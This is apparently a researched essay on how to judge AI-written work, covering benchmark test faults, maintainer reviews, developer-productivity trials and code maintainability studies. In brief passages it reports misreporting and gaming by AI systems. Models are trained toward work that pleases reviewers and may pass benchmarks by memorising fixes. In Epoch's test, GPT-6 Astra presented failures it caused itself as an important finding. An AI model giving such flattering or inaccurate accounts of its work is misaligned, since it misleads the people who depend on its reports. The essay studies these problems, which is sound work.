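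Human authors also write to please reviewers. They learn which results journals like, leave out comparisons that weaken their case, and describe lucky guesses as predictions. But a researcher gets perhaps a few hundred reviews in a career, and a colleague can ask her which part of the paper worries her most. A model can receive far more feedback during training, all of it pushing the model towards work that reviewers approve of, so the pressure on AI work is probably stronger. However, developers can change how they train a model much faster than a profession can change its incentives.

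Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after training, so their results do not show whether AI errors are harder to see than human ones. Researchers could test this by giving the same reviewers flawed work by people and by AI, matched for difficulty and severity, without revealing who wrote which. But they could only include faults that somebody had already found, so they would miss the best-hidden faults in both kinds of work.

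## Do tests and benchmark scores show whether AI work is useful?

SWE-bench is a family of benchmarks that test how well AI agents fix problems in real software. Its best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 problems that people had already fixed in twelve popular Python projects. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) explains the scoring. The agent gets the original report of the problem and the code as it stood before the human fix, then writes a patch. A program applies the patch and runs two sets of tests, and the patch must pass both to succeed. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. The pass-to-pass tests passed both times, so they check whether the patch breaks something that used to work.

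A score of 80% therefore means that 80% of the patches passed the tests. It means that 80% are fit for use only if the tests are correct and cover everything that matters. The tasks are also narrow. About 90% would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and nearly half come from one project, Django.

### Are the tests right?

SWE-bench uses tests that the original developers wrote to check their own fixes, so a test may require something that the problem report never mentioned. In one SWE-bench Verified task, for example, the report describes trouble with negative hours, but the tests also cover negative minutes.

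In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that 5–10% of the Verified tasks were faulty. They found 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, inspected 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. This method can find tests that reject correct patches, but not tests that accept wrong ones, because those tasks look solved. Shen and colleagues later estimated that one in six Django patches that pass the original tests is wrong.

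In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using Verified to measure the most advanced models. According to *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026), it did so because of badly designed tests and contamination, meaning that models may have seen the answers during training. OpenAI instead recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer, more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

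OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes four kinds of fault.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require details of the original fix that the task description doesn't mention | Too low |
| Underspecified prompt | The description omits a requirement that the tests check and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer | Too low |
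| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only part of the requested feature, so incomplete patches pass | Too high |
| Misleading prompt | The description points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Too low |

In the audit, an automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and several models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which often clarifies an ambiguous description. A researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. This process marked 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, as broken.

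Five experienced engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks. They formed a first opinion from the description, the tests and the original fix before looking at the automated analysis. They marked 249 tasks as broken, or 34.1%.

The engineers and the agents agreed more on whether a task was broken than on what was wrong with it. For every flagged task, the engineers' most common label was some kind of fault rather than "not broken", but their choice of fault matched the agents' in only 74% of cases. They differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers saw as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

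One possible reason is that an overly strict test can be spotted when it fails a good patch, but when a low-coverage test passes an incomplete patch, nothing looks wrong. To notice the problem, the investigator has to think of a test that nobody wrote, much as the engineer reviewing the honesty paper has to think of a comparison that nobody ran.

Both percentages may be too low, because neither the agents nor the engineers closely examined the 445 tasks that the filter passed. If 5% of those are also broken, the engineers' total rises from 34% to 37%.

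OpenAI also had a commercial reason to find fault with the benchmark. Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* attributes the 80.3% score to a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and 58.6% to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. But OpenAI had itself recommended the benchmark, and outsiders can check the public tasks.

### What a score means when some tests are wrong

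If the engineers are right, only 65.9% of the tasks are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 14.4% of the benchmark. Tasks whose main fault was low coverage can explain at most 9.4% of the benchmark. The other broken tasks it passed, at least 5% of the benchmark, had tests that were supposedly unfair. The model may have worked out the unstated requirement from the surrounding code, guessed it, or remembered the original fix from training. Some of these tasks may also have had weak tests as a secondary fault.

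Faulty tests distort high scores more than low ones. Suppose 70 of a benchmark's 100 tasks have sound tests. Another 20 have tests so strict that only a quarter of correct patches pass, and the last 10 have tests so weak that all correct patches and 80% of wrong ones pass.

| Tasks the model really solves | Its benchmark score |
|---|---|
| 30% | 31% |
| 60% | 54% |
| 95% | 81% |
| 100% | 85% |

For a weak model, the undeserved passes roughly offset the undeserved failures. A strong model produces few wrong patches for weak tests to pass, so the strict tests lower its score. The difference between solving 95% and 100% of the tasks shrinks to four points in the score, although that difference matters a lot to anyone deciding whether to review the work. A model that had memorized the original fixes could even score higher than one that solved every task without having seen them.

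OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers would write specifically for testing AI. It attributes the benchmark's faults to where the tasks come from. People often settle the details of a code change in long discussions, so the description, the final code and the tests may not match. Tests written to check one fix are also a poor standard for judging other fixes.

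Other benchmarks have similar problems. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to grade four more (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Writing new tasks won't remove every error, since even specialists made mistakes in their own solutions to physics problems.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

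Even correct tests cover only part of what makes a change acceptable. To see how much they leave out, METR, which evaluates AI models, asked maintainers to review patches written for SWE-bench Verified and published the results in March 2026.

Four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They accepted each change or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason. METR told them that some changes came from people, but not who or what had written each one. The AI changes came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the review leaves out more than a year of progress since then.

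In the main analysis, maintainers saw only changes that had passed the tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected. To check this shortcut, METR also showed them 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The maintainers judged that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid change on only one of these problems.

METR also needed to know how often maintainers reject good work, so it mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. On this second review, the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. That is still more agreement than at NeurIPS, where a second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted.

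METR treated the 68% as the best score anyone could expect and divided the AI scores by it. For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%. The human changes had all passed the tests, so METR didn't need to adjust the test scores.

| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between test scores and maintainers' verdicts | 34.9 points | 24.2 points |

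Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of all the AI changes passed the tests and that maintainers would accept about 23% of all the changes, or 33% after adjustment. Maintainers would therefore reject about 61% of the changes that passed the tests, or about 42% after adjustment. METR rounds this to roughly half in its summary.

The maintainers rejected changes that had passed the tests for three main reasons. Some changes did not properly solve the problem and some broke other code, which were functional faults the tests had missed. Others worked but were badly written, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Ordinary tests don't measure these qualities.

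Maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults among the changes that had passed. They accepted Claude Opus 4's changes barely more often than 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of Opus 4's changes now failed only on quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Claude models, although it passed about as many tests as the best of them.

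METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both figures are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are short and similar in length.

### Does the adjustment treat human and AI changes fairly?

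Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers are equally likely to reject a good change whether a person or an AI wrote it. It also assumes that they never accept a bad one. Let *t* be the share of AI changes that are good enough, *h* the share of good changes that maintainers accept, and *w* the share of bad changes that they accept. Then they accept

*th* + (1 − *t*)*w*

of all the changes. Dividing this by *h* gives *t* only if *w* is zero. Suppose maintainers accept 10% of bad changes. If they accept 39% of the AI changes that passed the tests, then 50% of those changes are good enough, while the adjusted score would be 57%. Careless approval of bad work therefore makes the AI look better than it is.

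Other possible errors would make the AI look worse than it is. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes, because these were already part of their projects, and accepted them more readily. That would make the 68% too high and the adjusted AI scores too low. The maintainers may also have recognised an AI's style and judged the work more harshly. METR hid the source of each change but does not claim that this made it impossible to guess.

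These biases would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. Maintainers rejected 32% of the human changes, but if every AI change that passed the tests were good, they would have had to reject about 61% of good AI changes.

Chance is a smaller concern, although METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure is based on only 47 human changes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. The adjusted gap would be about 15 points at 54% and about 29 points at 80%.

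The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments remains under a more lenient standard. Maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being ready to merge. About 85% of the human-written changes scored at least 80%, so around half of the human-written changes they rejected were near misses, and taste may have decided those rejections. When METR counted near misses as successes, the unadjusted gap was still 23.8 percentage points, so it isn't mainly due to fussiness about final details.

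It is less clear how far the result applies to other projects. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer in the study, so pytest's larger gap could reflect unusually high standards in the project or just in that maintainer.

The study also gave each agent only one attempt, with no feedback, while human contributors can usually revise a change until the maintainer is satisfied. A developer who asked the agent to shorten its code or follow the project's conventions might have got an acceptable version within minutes. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as evidence of a limit on what the agents could do.

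It also found weak signs that the gap was growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rate, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn the difference was reversed. This is too little evidence to say whether progress on tests is becoming less useful.

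### Do developers finish their work faster?

A change that fails review can still be useful if repairing it takes less time than writing it from scratch. Researchers can measure this by letting developers use AI on some tasks but not others and comparing how long the tasks take.

METR ran such a trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose their own tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. This surprised METR, partly because the best models could already solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainer study suggests part of the explanation, since many of those solutions would have needed more work.

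A second trial began in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they no longer trust this kind of trial to measure the current effect of AI. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

| | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
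| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks where METR had ruled out AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also put people off.

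A trial can miss much of AI's benefit if developers leave out tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40. The average saving is 23%. If she leaves out 30 of those 40 tasks, the average saving in the trial will be about 11%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for such differences in the data that METR did collect. AI shortened tasks by 6% overall, but by 12% where developers had expected a large time saving. The largest estimated saving for any one developer was 25%, but this is probably partly luck because it is the highest of 57 noisy estimates. The reanalysis supports METR's view that the missing tasks matter, but it can't estimate the time saved on tasks that developers never submitted.

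Measuring time also became harder. Some participants worked on something else while an agent was running and had trouble saying how long each task took. Others said their finished work differed with and without AI, for example in code quality or the amount of documentation, so the recorded times were not always for equivalent work.

Asking developers how much time they save avoids these problems but introduces a worse one, since developers can misjudge the effect of AI. In the first trial, they overestimated it by about 40 percentage points. Developers who believe AI makes them faster may therefore be working more slowly, and an employer who surveys them may draw the same wrong conclusion.

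A later METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, gave all participants eight hours to speed up the same program for training a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

Participants in this pilot couldn't hold back tasks, and none had to work without AI. But the pilot compares one AI model with another, so its result can't be compared directly with the earlier slowdown. The task also has an unusually clear measure of success, the running time of a program, so the result doesn't show how much faster people would design a study of honesty in language models.

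### Faster work and more valuable work

Even a correct measure of speed can overstate how useful AI is. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question.

People may use AI for tasks that are now quick but were never very important. METR's example is an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data, which would once have taken much longer to build but adds little to the project. People can also use AI to do important work that nobody could have done before, and a measure of speed would not capture that.

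The value figures rest on self-reports as well. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Their knowledge of the earlier trial may have made them more realistic, or too sceptical.

Faster coding also raises a researcher's output by less than the coding speed-up if other work still takes as long as before. In a July analysis, METR (2026) used a standard economic model of this. Suppose coding took a share *β* of the researcher's time before AI, and AI makes it *g* times as fast. If she then divides her time as well as possible, her output grows by a factor *U*, where

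*U*ᵏ = *βg*ᵏ + (1 − *β*).

The number *k* depends on how easily extra code can replace other work. If coding took half her time and is now four times as fast, she produces 1.6 times as much when she needs code and other work in fixed proportions (*k* = −1), and 2.5 times as much when extra code can easily replace the other work (*k* = 1). METR tests a range of values because nobody knows which is right for AI research.

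Checking code takes time from a reviewer's other work. If AI writes code four times as fast but each line takes as long to check as before, review can soon fill most of her day.

### Could AI do an employee's task from start to finish?

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on work that Epoch's employees do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Six models attempted 11 tasks, and Epoch scored the results against requirements it would expect an employee to meet. In October the best-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch considers a task safe to automate when a model meets 100% of its requirements.

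In November, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, but neither they nor the other four models met Epoch's standard for an employee.

An AI that scores 65% may save an employee less than 65% of the work, because the requirements it missed may be the hardest ones and someone has to find out which they are. Even a much higher score can leave many tasks unfinished. If a task has ten requirements and an AI meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only about 60% of the time.

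In the October test, GPT-6 Astra made one mistake that would have been especially easy to miss in a finished report. While running a small experiment, it limited the length of other models' outputs so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the conclusion might have found it interesting enough to build on.

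Epoch's test is closer to real work than SWE-bench, but people still have to judge the results. Maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human changes that their own projects had already merged, so some of Epoch's employees might also score below 100% on its tasks. Knowing their scores would make the AI scores much easier to interpret. The test also covers only one organisation and 11 tasks, several of which are fuzzy.

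The set of tasks also changes as AI improves. Epoch dropped a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping such tasks keeps the test difficult, but the average score could then stay at 65% while AI does more of Epoch's work. The number of tasks handed over to AI may therefore be the better measure.

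### More ideas than anyone can test

Saving time on each step doesn't necessarily produce more finished research. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) describes a study in which Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported saving about seven hours a week with AI, but 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection.

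Checking AI output uses up some of the time AI saves. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's lead authors, as saying that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it on checking. Someone who saves seven hours a week would then spend more than an hour and three-quarters of that time checking. In biology, checking a predicted protein function can mean making the protein and testing it in a living system, which may take longer than all the work AI sped up.

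The growing backlog is useful if laboratories can pick out the best hypotheses. A laboratory that can run ten experiments a year would then gain from having 200 hypotheses instead of 20. Otherwise, the extra 180 mostly add reading. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, but suspected that many were worth considering. Experts also choose inconsistently between plausible projects, as the safety researchers' near-random agreement on proposals showed. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) names validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question facing science funders and policymakers.

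About half of the scientists also said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects. Safer projects might succeed more often but make important discoveries less likely, and we couldn't detect this loss by counting hours saved or experiments completed.

These are all self-reports, and developers in METR's first trial were badly wrong about their own speed. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Google also sells AI tools, so it has a commercial interest in favorable results. The reports of growing backlogs are more convincing than the seven-hour figure because they suggest a limit on how much the tools help, which goes against that interest.

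### What it costs to wait for results

Measuring end results avoids some of the problems with tests, but it takes time. METR's second trial started in August 2025 and its results appeared the following February. By then, developers had moved on to newer tools, and some had changed how they worked. A benchmark run takes far less time, so companies can use it to compare versions of a model during development.

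Measurements of end results are also noisy. For new developers, METR's interval ran from a 15% time saving to a 9% slowdown. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many tasks, and each task done without AI means paying someone to work more slowly. That cost rises as AI improves, because the time difference between working with and without it grows.

It can be hard to tell why results improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the summary of the estimates in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation.

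The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included models from other companies. METR saw much more evidence than outsiders can, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The measure of progress also came largely from tasks with clear answers. A study of end results can therefore depend on the kind of benchmark score it was meant to replace.

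A fault can even produce good results. For example, the agent's data-splitting routine leaves near-duplicates in both the training and test data, so someone who judged the routine by the scores of the group's later models would conclude that it had helped. To discover the mistake, the group would need new test data that had never gone through the routine.

Waiting to see whether AI work fails in use is most dangerous when failures are rare but serious. Suppose a team wants to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 AI-written changes causes a serious failure. It would need to see about 3,000 changes in a row without one, and to follow each change long enough for a failure to appear. The team can do this if a failure only makes a web page load slowly, but if a failure makes a medical device give the wrong dose, the trial could harm patients.

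Releasing a change to a few users first limits the damage from any faults, but evidence also accumulates more slowly. With 1% of the users, it takes 100 times as long to observe the same number of uses. Some faults appear only at full scale or after people have come to rely on the system.

The engineer would face the same problem if she waited for real use to test the honesty paper's training method. If the method scores well on the paper's test but doesn't work in real use, models will already have deceived people by the time anyone finds out.

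## How can code design be judged when several designs are good?

The agent's data-splitting routine has to remove duplicate records before it divides the data. Suppose the agent has fixed the problem with stray spaces and now offers the engineer two versions. Both treat records as duplicates if they differ only in capital letters or in spaces at either end. The direct version does the whole job in one function:

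```python
def remove_duplicates(records):
    seen = set()
    kept = []
    for record in records:
        key = record.strip().lower()
        if key not in seen:
            seen.add(key)
            kept.append(record)
    return kept
```

The extensible version keeps the steps for comparing records in a list of rules, so that other people can supply their own:

```python
RULES = [str.strip, str.lower]

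def make_key(record, rules):
    for rule in rules:
        record = rule(record)
    return record

def remove_duplicates(records, rules=RULES):
    seen = set()
    kept = []
    for record in records:
        key = make_key(record, rules)
        if key not in seen:
            seen.add(key)
            kept.append(record)
    return kept
```

The better design depends on what people ask for later. Running the two versions today can't show which one it is, because with the standard rules they return the same records for any data.

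| Later request | Direct version | Extensible version |
|---|---|---|
| None | No work | No work, but everyone who reads the code has five more lines to read |
| Another group wants to ignore punctuation, in its own data only | Add a setting to the function, or copy it | Pass in one more rule |
| Records that are 90% alike must count as duplicates | Rewrite the loop | Rewrite the loop, and decide what to do about rules that other code already passes in |

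The 90% request doesn't fit the extensible version because each rule changes one record at a time, while similarity depends on two records together.

Suppose the extensible version takes 20 minutes longer to write and review. It saves 60 minutes if another group needs its own rule, but costs an extra 30 minutes if the group has to compare records in pairs. If these requests have probabilities *p* and *q*, the extensible version is worth building when

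60*p* − 30*q* > 20.

A reviewer who puts *p* at 50% and *q* at 10% expects to save 27 minutes of later work and chooses the extensible version. A colleague who puts *p* at 30% and *q* at 20% expects to save only 12 minutes and chooses the direct version. If the other group asks for its own rule next month, that hardly shows the colleague was wrong, because events with a 30% chance happen often.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) uses an international standard that defines maintainability as how effectively and efficiently people can modify software to improve, correct or adapt it. *A Survey on Large Language Model Impact on Software Evolvability and Maintainability* (Matias, Freire and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from evolvability, the capacity to take on substantial changes over a system's life. Evolvability includes extensibility, which means people can add features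 with little effect on the existing parts. The direct version is probably easier to correct, and the extensible version is easier to extend, but only in the direction its author foresaw.

### What experts, standards and preferences can settle

Most projects leave design to the opinion of experienced developers. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had already merged, although design was only one of their possible reasons. There is little direct evidence of how often experts agree about design alone.

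CodeScene, a company that sells code-analysis tools, gives each file a "CodeHealth" score based on more than 25 known warning signs. Borg, who works there, and colleagues report that the score did better than competing measures on a set of expert-rated files. More usefully, their earlier work linked low scores to higher maintenance costs and more defects, though this could partly be because the messiest files also contain the code for the hardest tasks.

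A project can avoid some arguments by writing its standards down. Whether a change follows a rule is much clearer than whether it is well designed, and a program can often check it. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, had AI agents fix rule violations in a messy Java project. Violations fell from 49 to 13 per thousand lines, but cognitive complexity, a measure that penalises nested loops and branches, fell only from 108 to 103 per thousand lines. Splitting a huge function into smaller ones mostly moved the complexity around, and the agents declined to restructure a few of the largest pieces of code. A program can use rules like these to find dead code and duplicated text, but not to determine whether the engineer's group will ever need a list of comparison rules.

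Reviewers can also compare two designs side by side, which avoids the problem that some people give higher scores than others. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* compared several measures with developers' preferences between reorganised versions of code, and minimum description length matched best. This measure favours the version that takes the least information to write down in full. If lines of code are used as a rough substitute, the direct version is shorter at first, with 9 lines to the extensible version's 14. But if six groups each needed their own rules, six copies of the direct version would take 54 lines, while the extensible version would need about 20. So developers seem to like designs that remove repetition from code they can see, but their preferences are much weaker evidence about changes nobody has asked for yet.

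### Measuring complexity

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function. For ordinary code, it equals the number of places where the program can branch or loop, plus one. The direct version has one loop and one "if", so its complexity is 3. In the extensible version, `make_key` has one loop and scores 2, and `remove_duplicates` also scores 3.

| | Direct version | Extensible version |
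|---|---|---|
| Total complexity | 3 | 5 |
| Highest for any function | 3 | 3 |
| Average per function | 3 | 2.5 |

The extensible version is therefore worse, equal or better, depending on how we combine the scores. All the scores are far below 10, a common warning level.

Complexity also depends heavily on size. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 human-written functions with versions that AI models wrote from the same descriptions. The AI functions had about half as many lines and half the cyclomatic complexity. Complexity measures added little information beyond size. An AI function may be short because the solution is neat, or because it lacks a check that the human author had learned to include.

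*Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviewed 24 studies and also found mixed results, with both improvements and risks reported in the maintainability and complexity of AI code.

### Making the same change to human and agent code

We can test a design more directly by making a later change and seeing whether it succeeds. In June, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, introduced a method for this called CodeThread. Its 1,377 tasks are already-fixed problems from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and two similar benchmarks. The method has five steps:

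1. The researchers deleted the contents of the relevant functions as they stood before the fix, leaving only the functions' names and inputs.
2. An AI model described what the functions should do, and an agent wrote them again. The project's original code served as the human version.
3. The researchers kept an agent version only if it passed the tests of existing behaviour and did not already solve the later problem.
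4. The same agent then tried to solve the later problem twice, starting once from the human code and once from the agent code.
5. The benchmark's tests decided whether each attempt succeeded.

The next table covers the 406 tasks on which all four models got past the third step. It shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the agent built on agent code instead of human code.

| Benchmark (shared tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
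|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (99) | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (32) | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (259) | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench (16) | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Success fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons, rose in three and stayed the same in one. Some changes were tiny, such as those on FeatBench, where Claude's gain came from one task and GPT-5's fall from two. The 13.1-point fall for GLM 4.7 is stronger evidence, since it reflects a net loss of 34 tasks. On average, success fell by 8.2 points on tasks that involved reorganising code and by 4.1 points on bug fixes.

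Across all the tasks each model reached, there were 454 split cases, in which an agent succeeded from one starting point and failed from the other. In 292 of them (64.3%), the agent succeeded from the human code. Agents vary from one attempt to the next, so some cases would split even if the two starting points were identical, but that variation should favour human and agent code about equally. The agents made about 2,500 pairs of attempts, so they succeeded about five percentage points less often from agent code than from human code. The models are now more than one generation old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

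### Why complexity did not explain the gap

Patel and colleagues then looked for features that predicted which side would win a split case. They measured cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity and two kinds of size, both after the agent rewrote the functions and after the later change. Only one of these eight measures was a significant predictor. The human code was more likely to win when the agent wrote more lines for the later change on top of agent code than human code. The extra lines may be a symptom of difficulty rather than its cause. Extra cyclomatic complexity in the agent's rewritten functions multiplied the odds by 0.92, with a confidence interval of 0.53 to 1.61. This estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect, particularly as the measures tend to rise and fall together.

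Differences in input checks or error handling were more informative. When the agent's functions checked inputs or handled errors differently from the human ones, the odds that the human code would win were 1.83 times as high (1.15 to 2.92), which would turn an even chance into about 65%. An AI model labelled these differences, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 48 on whether the difference concerned inputs or errors.

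In one example, the agent's code disabled a menu option that the human code had left clickable, and the existing tests didn't detect the change. When the agent later added another option, it disabled that one too, and all nine tests for the new feature failed because a dialog box never opened. In another example, a human function stopped and reported failure when an operation went wrong, but the agent's version sometimes printed the error and continued. Neither difference changes the number of branches in the code much.

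Examples like these explain only part of the gap. In 262 of the cases where the human code won, the agent's functions differed from the human ones in more than style. A second AI check traced the failed test to that difference in only 54 of these cases (21%), and most of the other failures remain unexplained.

The examples also look more like hidden faults than poor design. If disabling the menu option was wrong, the agent's code was already faulty before anyone tried to extend it, and the early tests were too weak to catch the fault. In other cases the agent's choice may have been reasonable. Some of these benchmarks' tests are overly strict, so an agent could fail just for raising a different error than the original developers did. CodeThread does show that agent code can cause trouble later, but it is much less clear how much of that trouble comes from the code's structure.

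CodeThread's main limit is that an AI agent always made the later change. Patel and colleagues used agents because having people make the changes would have required too many developers. But *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) finds that people made 87.7% of the later modifications to agent-written code, though some of them may have had AI help that the records don't show. An unexpected error rule might confuse a person either more or less than an agent, and CodeThread's results don't show which.

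### What happens after many changes

In CodeThread, each piece of code gets one later change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) makes agents extend their own programs through three to eight stages, with 36 problems and 196 stages in total. The agents never see the tests or the future requirements. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool for searching Python files, then adds support for JavaScript and C++, more complicated searches, automatic corrections, and finally three more languages. An agent that builds Python into every part of its first version has to rewrite much of it later.

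To measure how the code changed, Orlanski and colleagues gave each function a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code).

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10. The direct version of `remove_duplicates` has a complexity of 3 and 9 lines, so its mass is 3 × √9, or 9. A program with ten such functions and one 25-line function with a complexity of 12 would have a total mass of 150. The large function accounts for 60 of that, so erosion is 40%. Splitting it into two functions with complexities of 6 and 7 would reduce erosion to zero, even if neither made sense on its own.

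Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs and over the histories of 53% of 473 human-written Python projects. It averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the human projects. In one run, an agent's main function grew from 38 lines to 240. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a small command-line tool may naturally keep more of its logic in one place than a large, mature project.

The current leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page includes newer models. Strict success at a stage requires passing every test for that stage and all earlier ones, while isolated success requires passing only that stage's tests. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy.

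| | Strict success | Isolated success | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, highest effort | 16.3% | 31.6% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium effort | 15.3% | 25.5% | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.3% | 32.1% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 14.3% | 29.6% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 27.6% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
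| Human projects (average) | – | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

Progress has been slow. GPT-5.5 had the best strict score in the original paper, and Astra's is only 1.5 points higher. Astra's code is now slightly less verbose than the average human project, but its erosion is still well above the human average.

Erosion doesn't predict success well across these models. GPT-6 Sol at medium effort has the highest erosion of all 34 runs on the leaderboard and the second-highest strict score. This is partly because strict success depends on much more than design. If an agent misses an unusual case at stage two and never fixes the mistake, every later stage also fails. The agents have to infer some of these cases from the description, so a failure may occasionally reflect an unclear requirement.

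Instructions to write cleaner code improved the quality scores but not the success rate. When Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a list of bad habits to avoid, its code's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but its strict success rate also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. On average across the models, quality still declined from stage to stage at about the same pace as without the instructions. A team that rewarded agents for low erosion could therefore get tidier programs that work less often.

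### When people maintain the code

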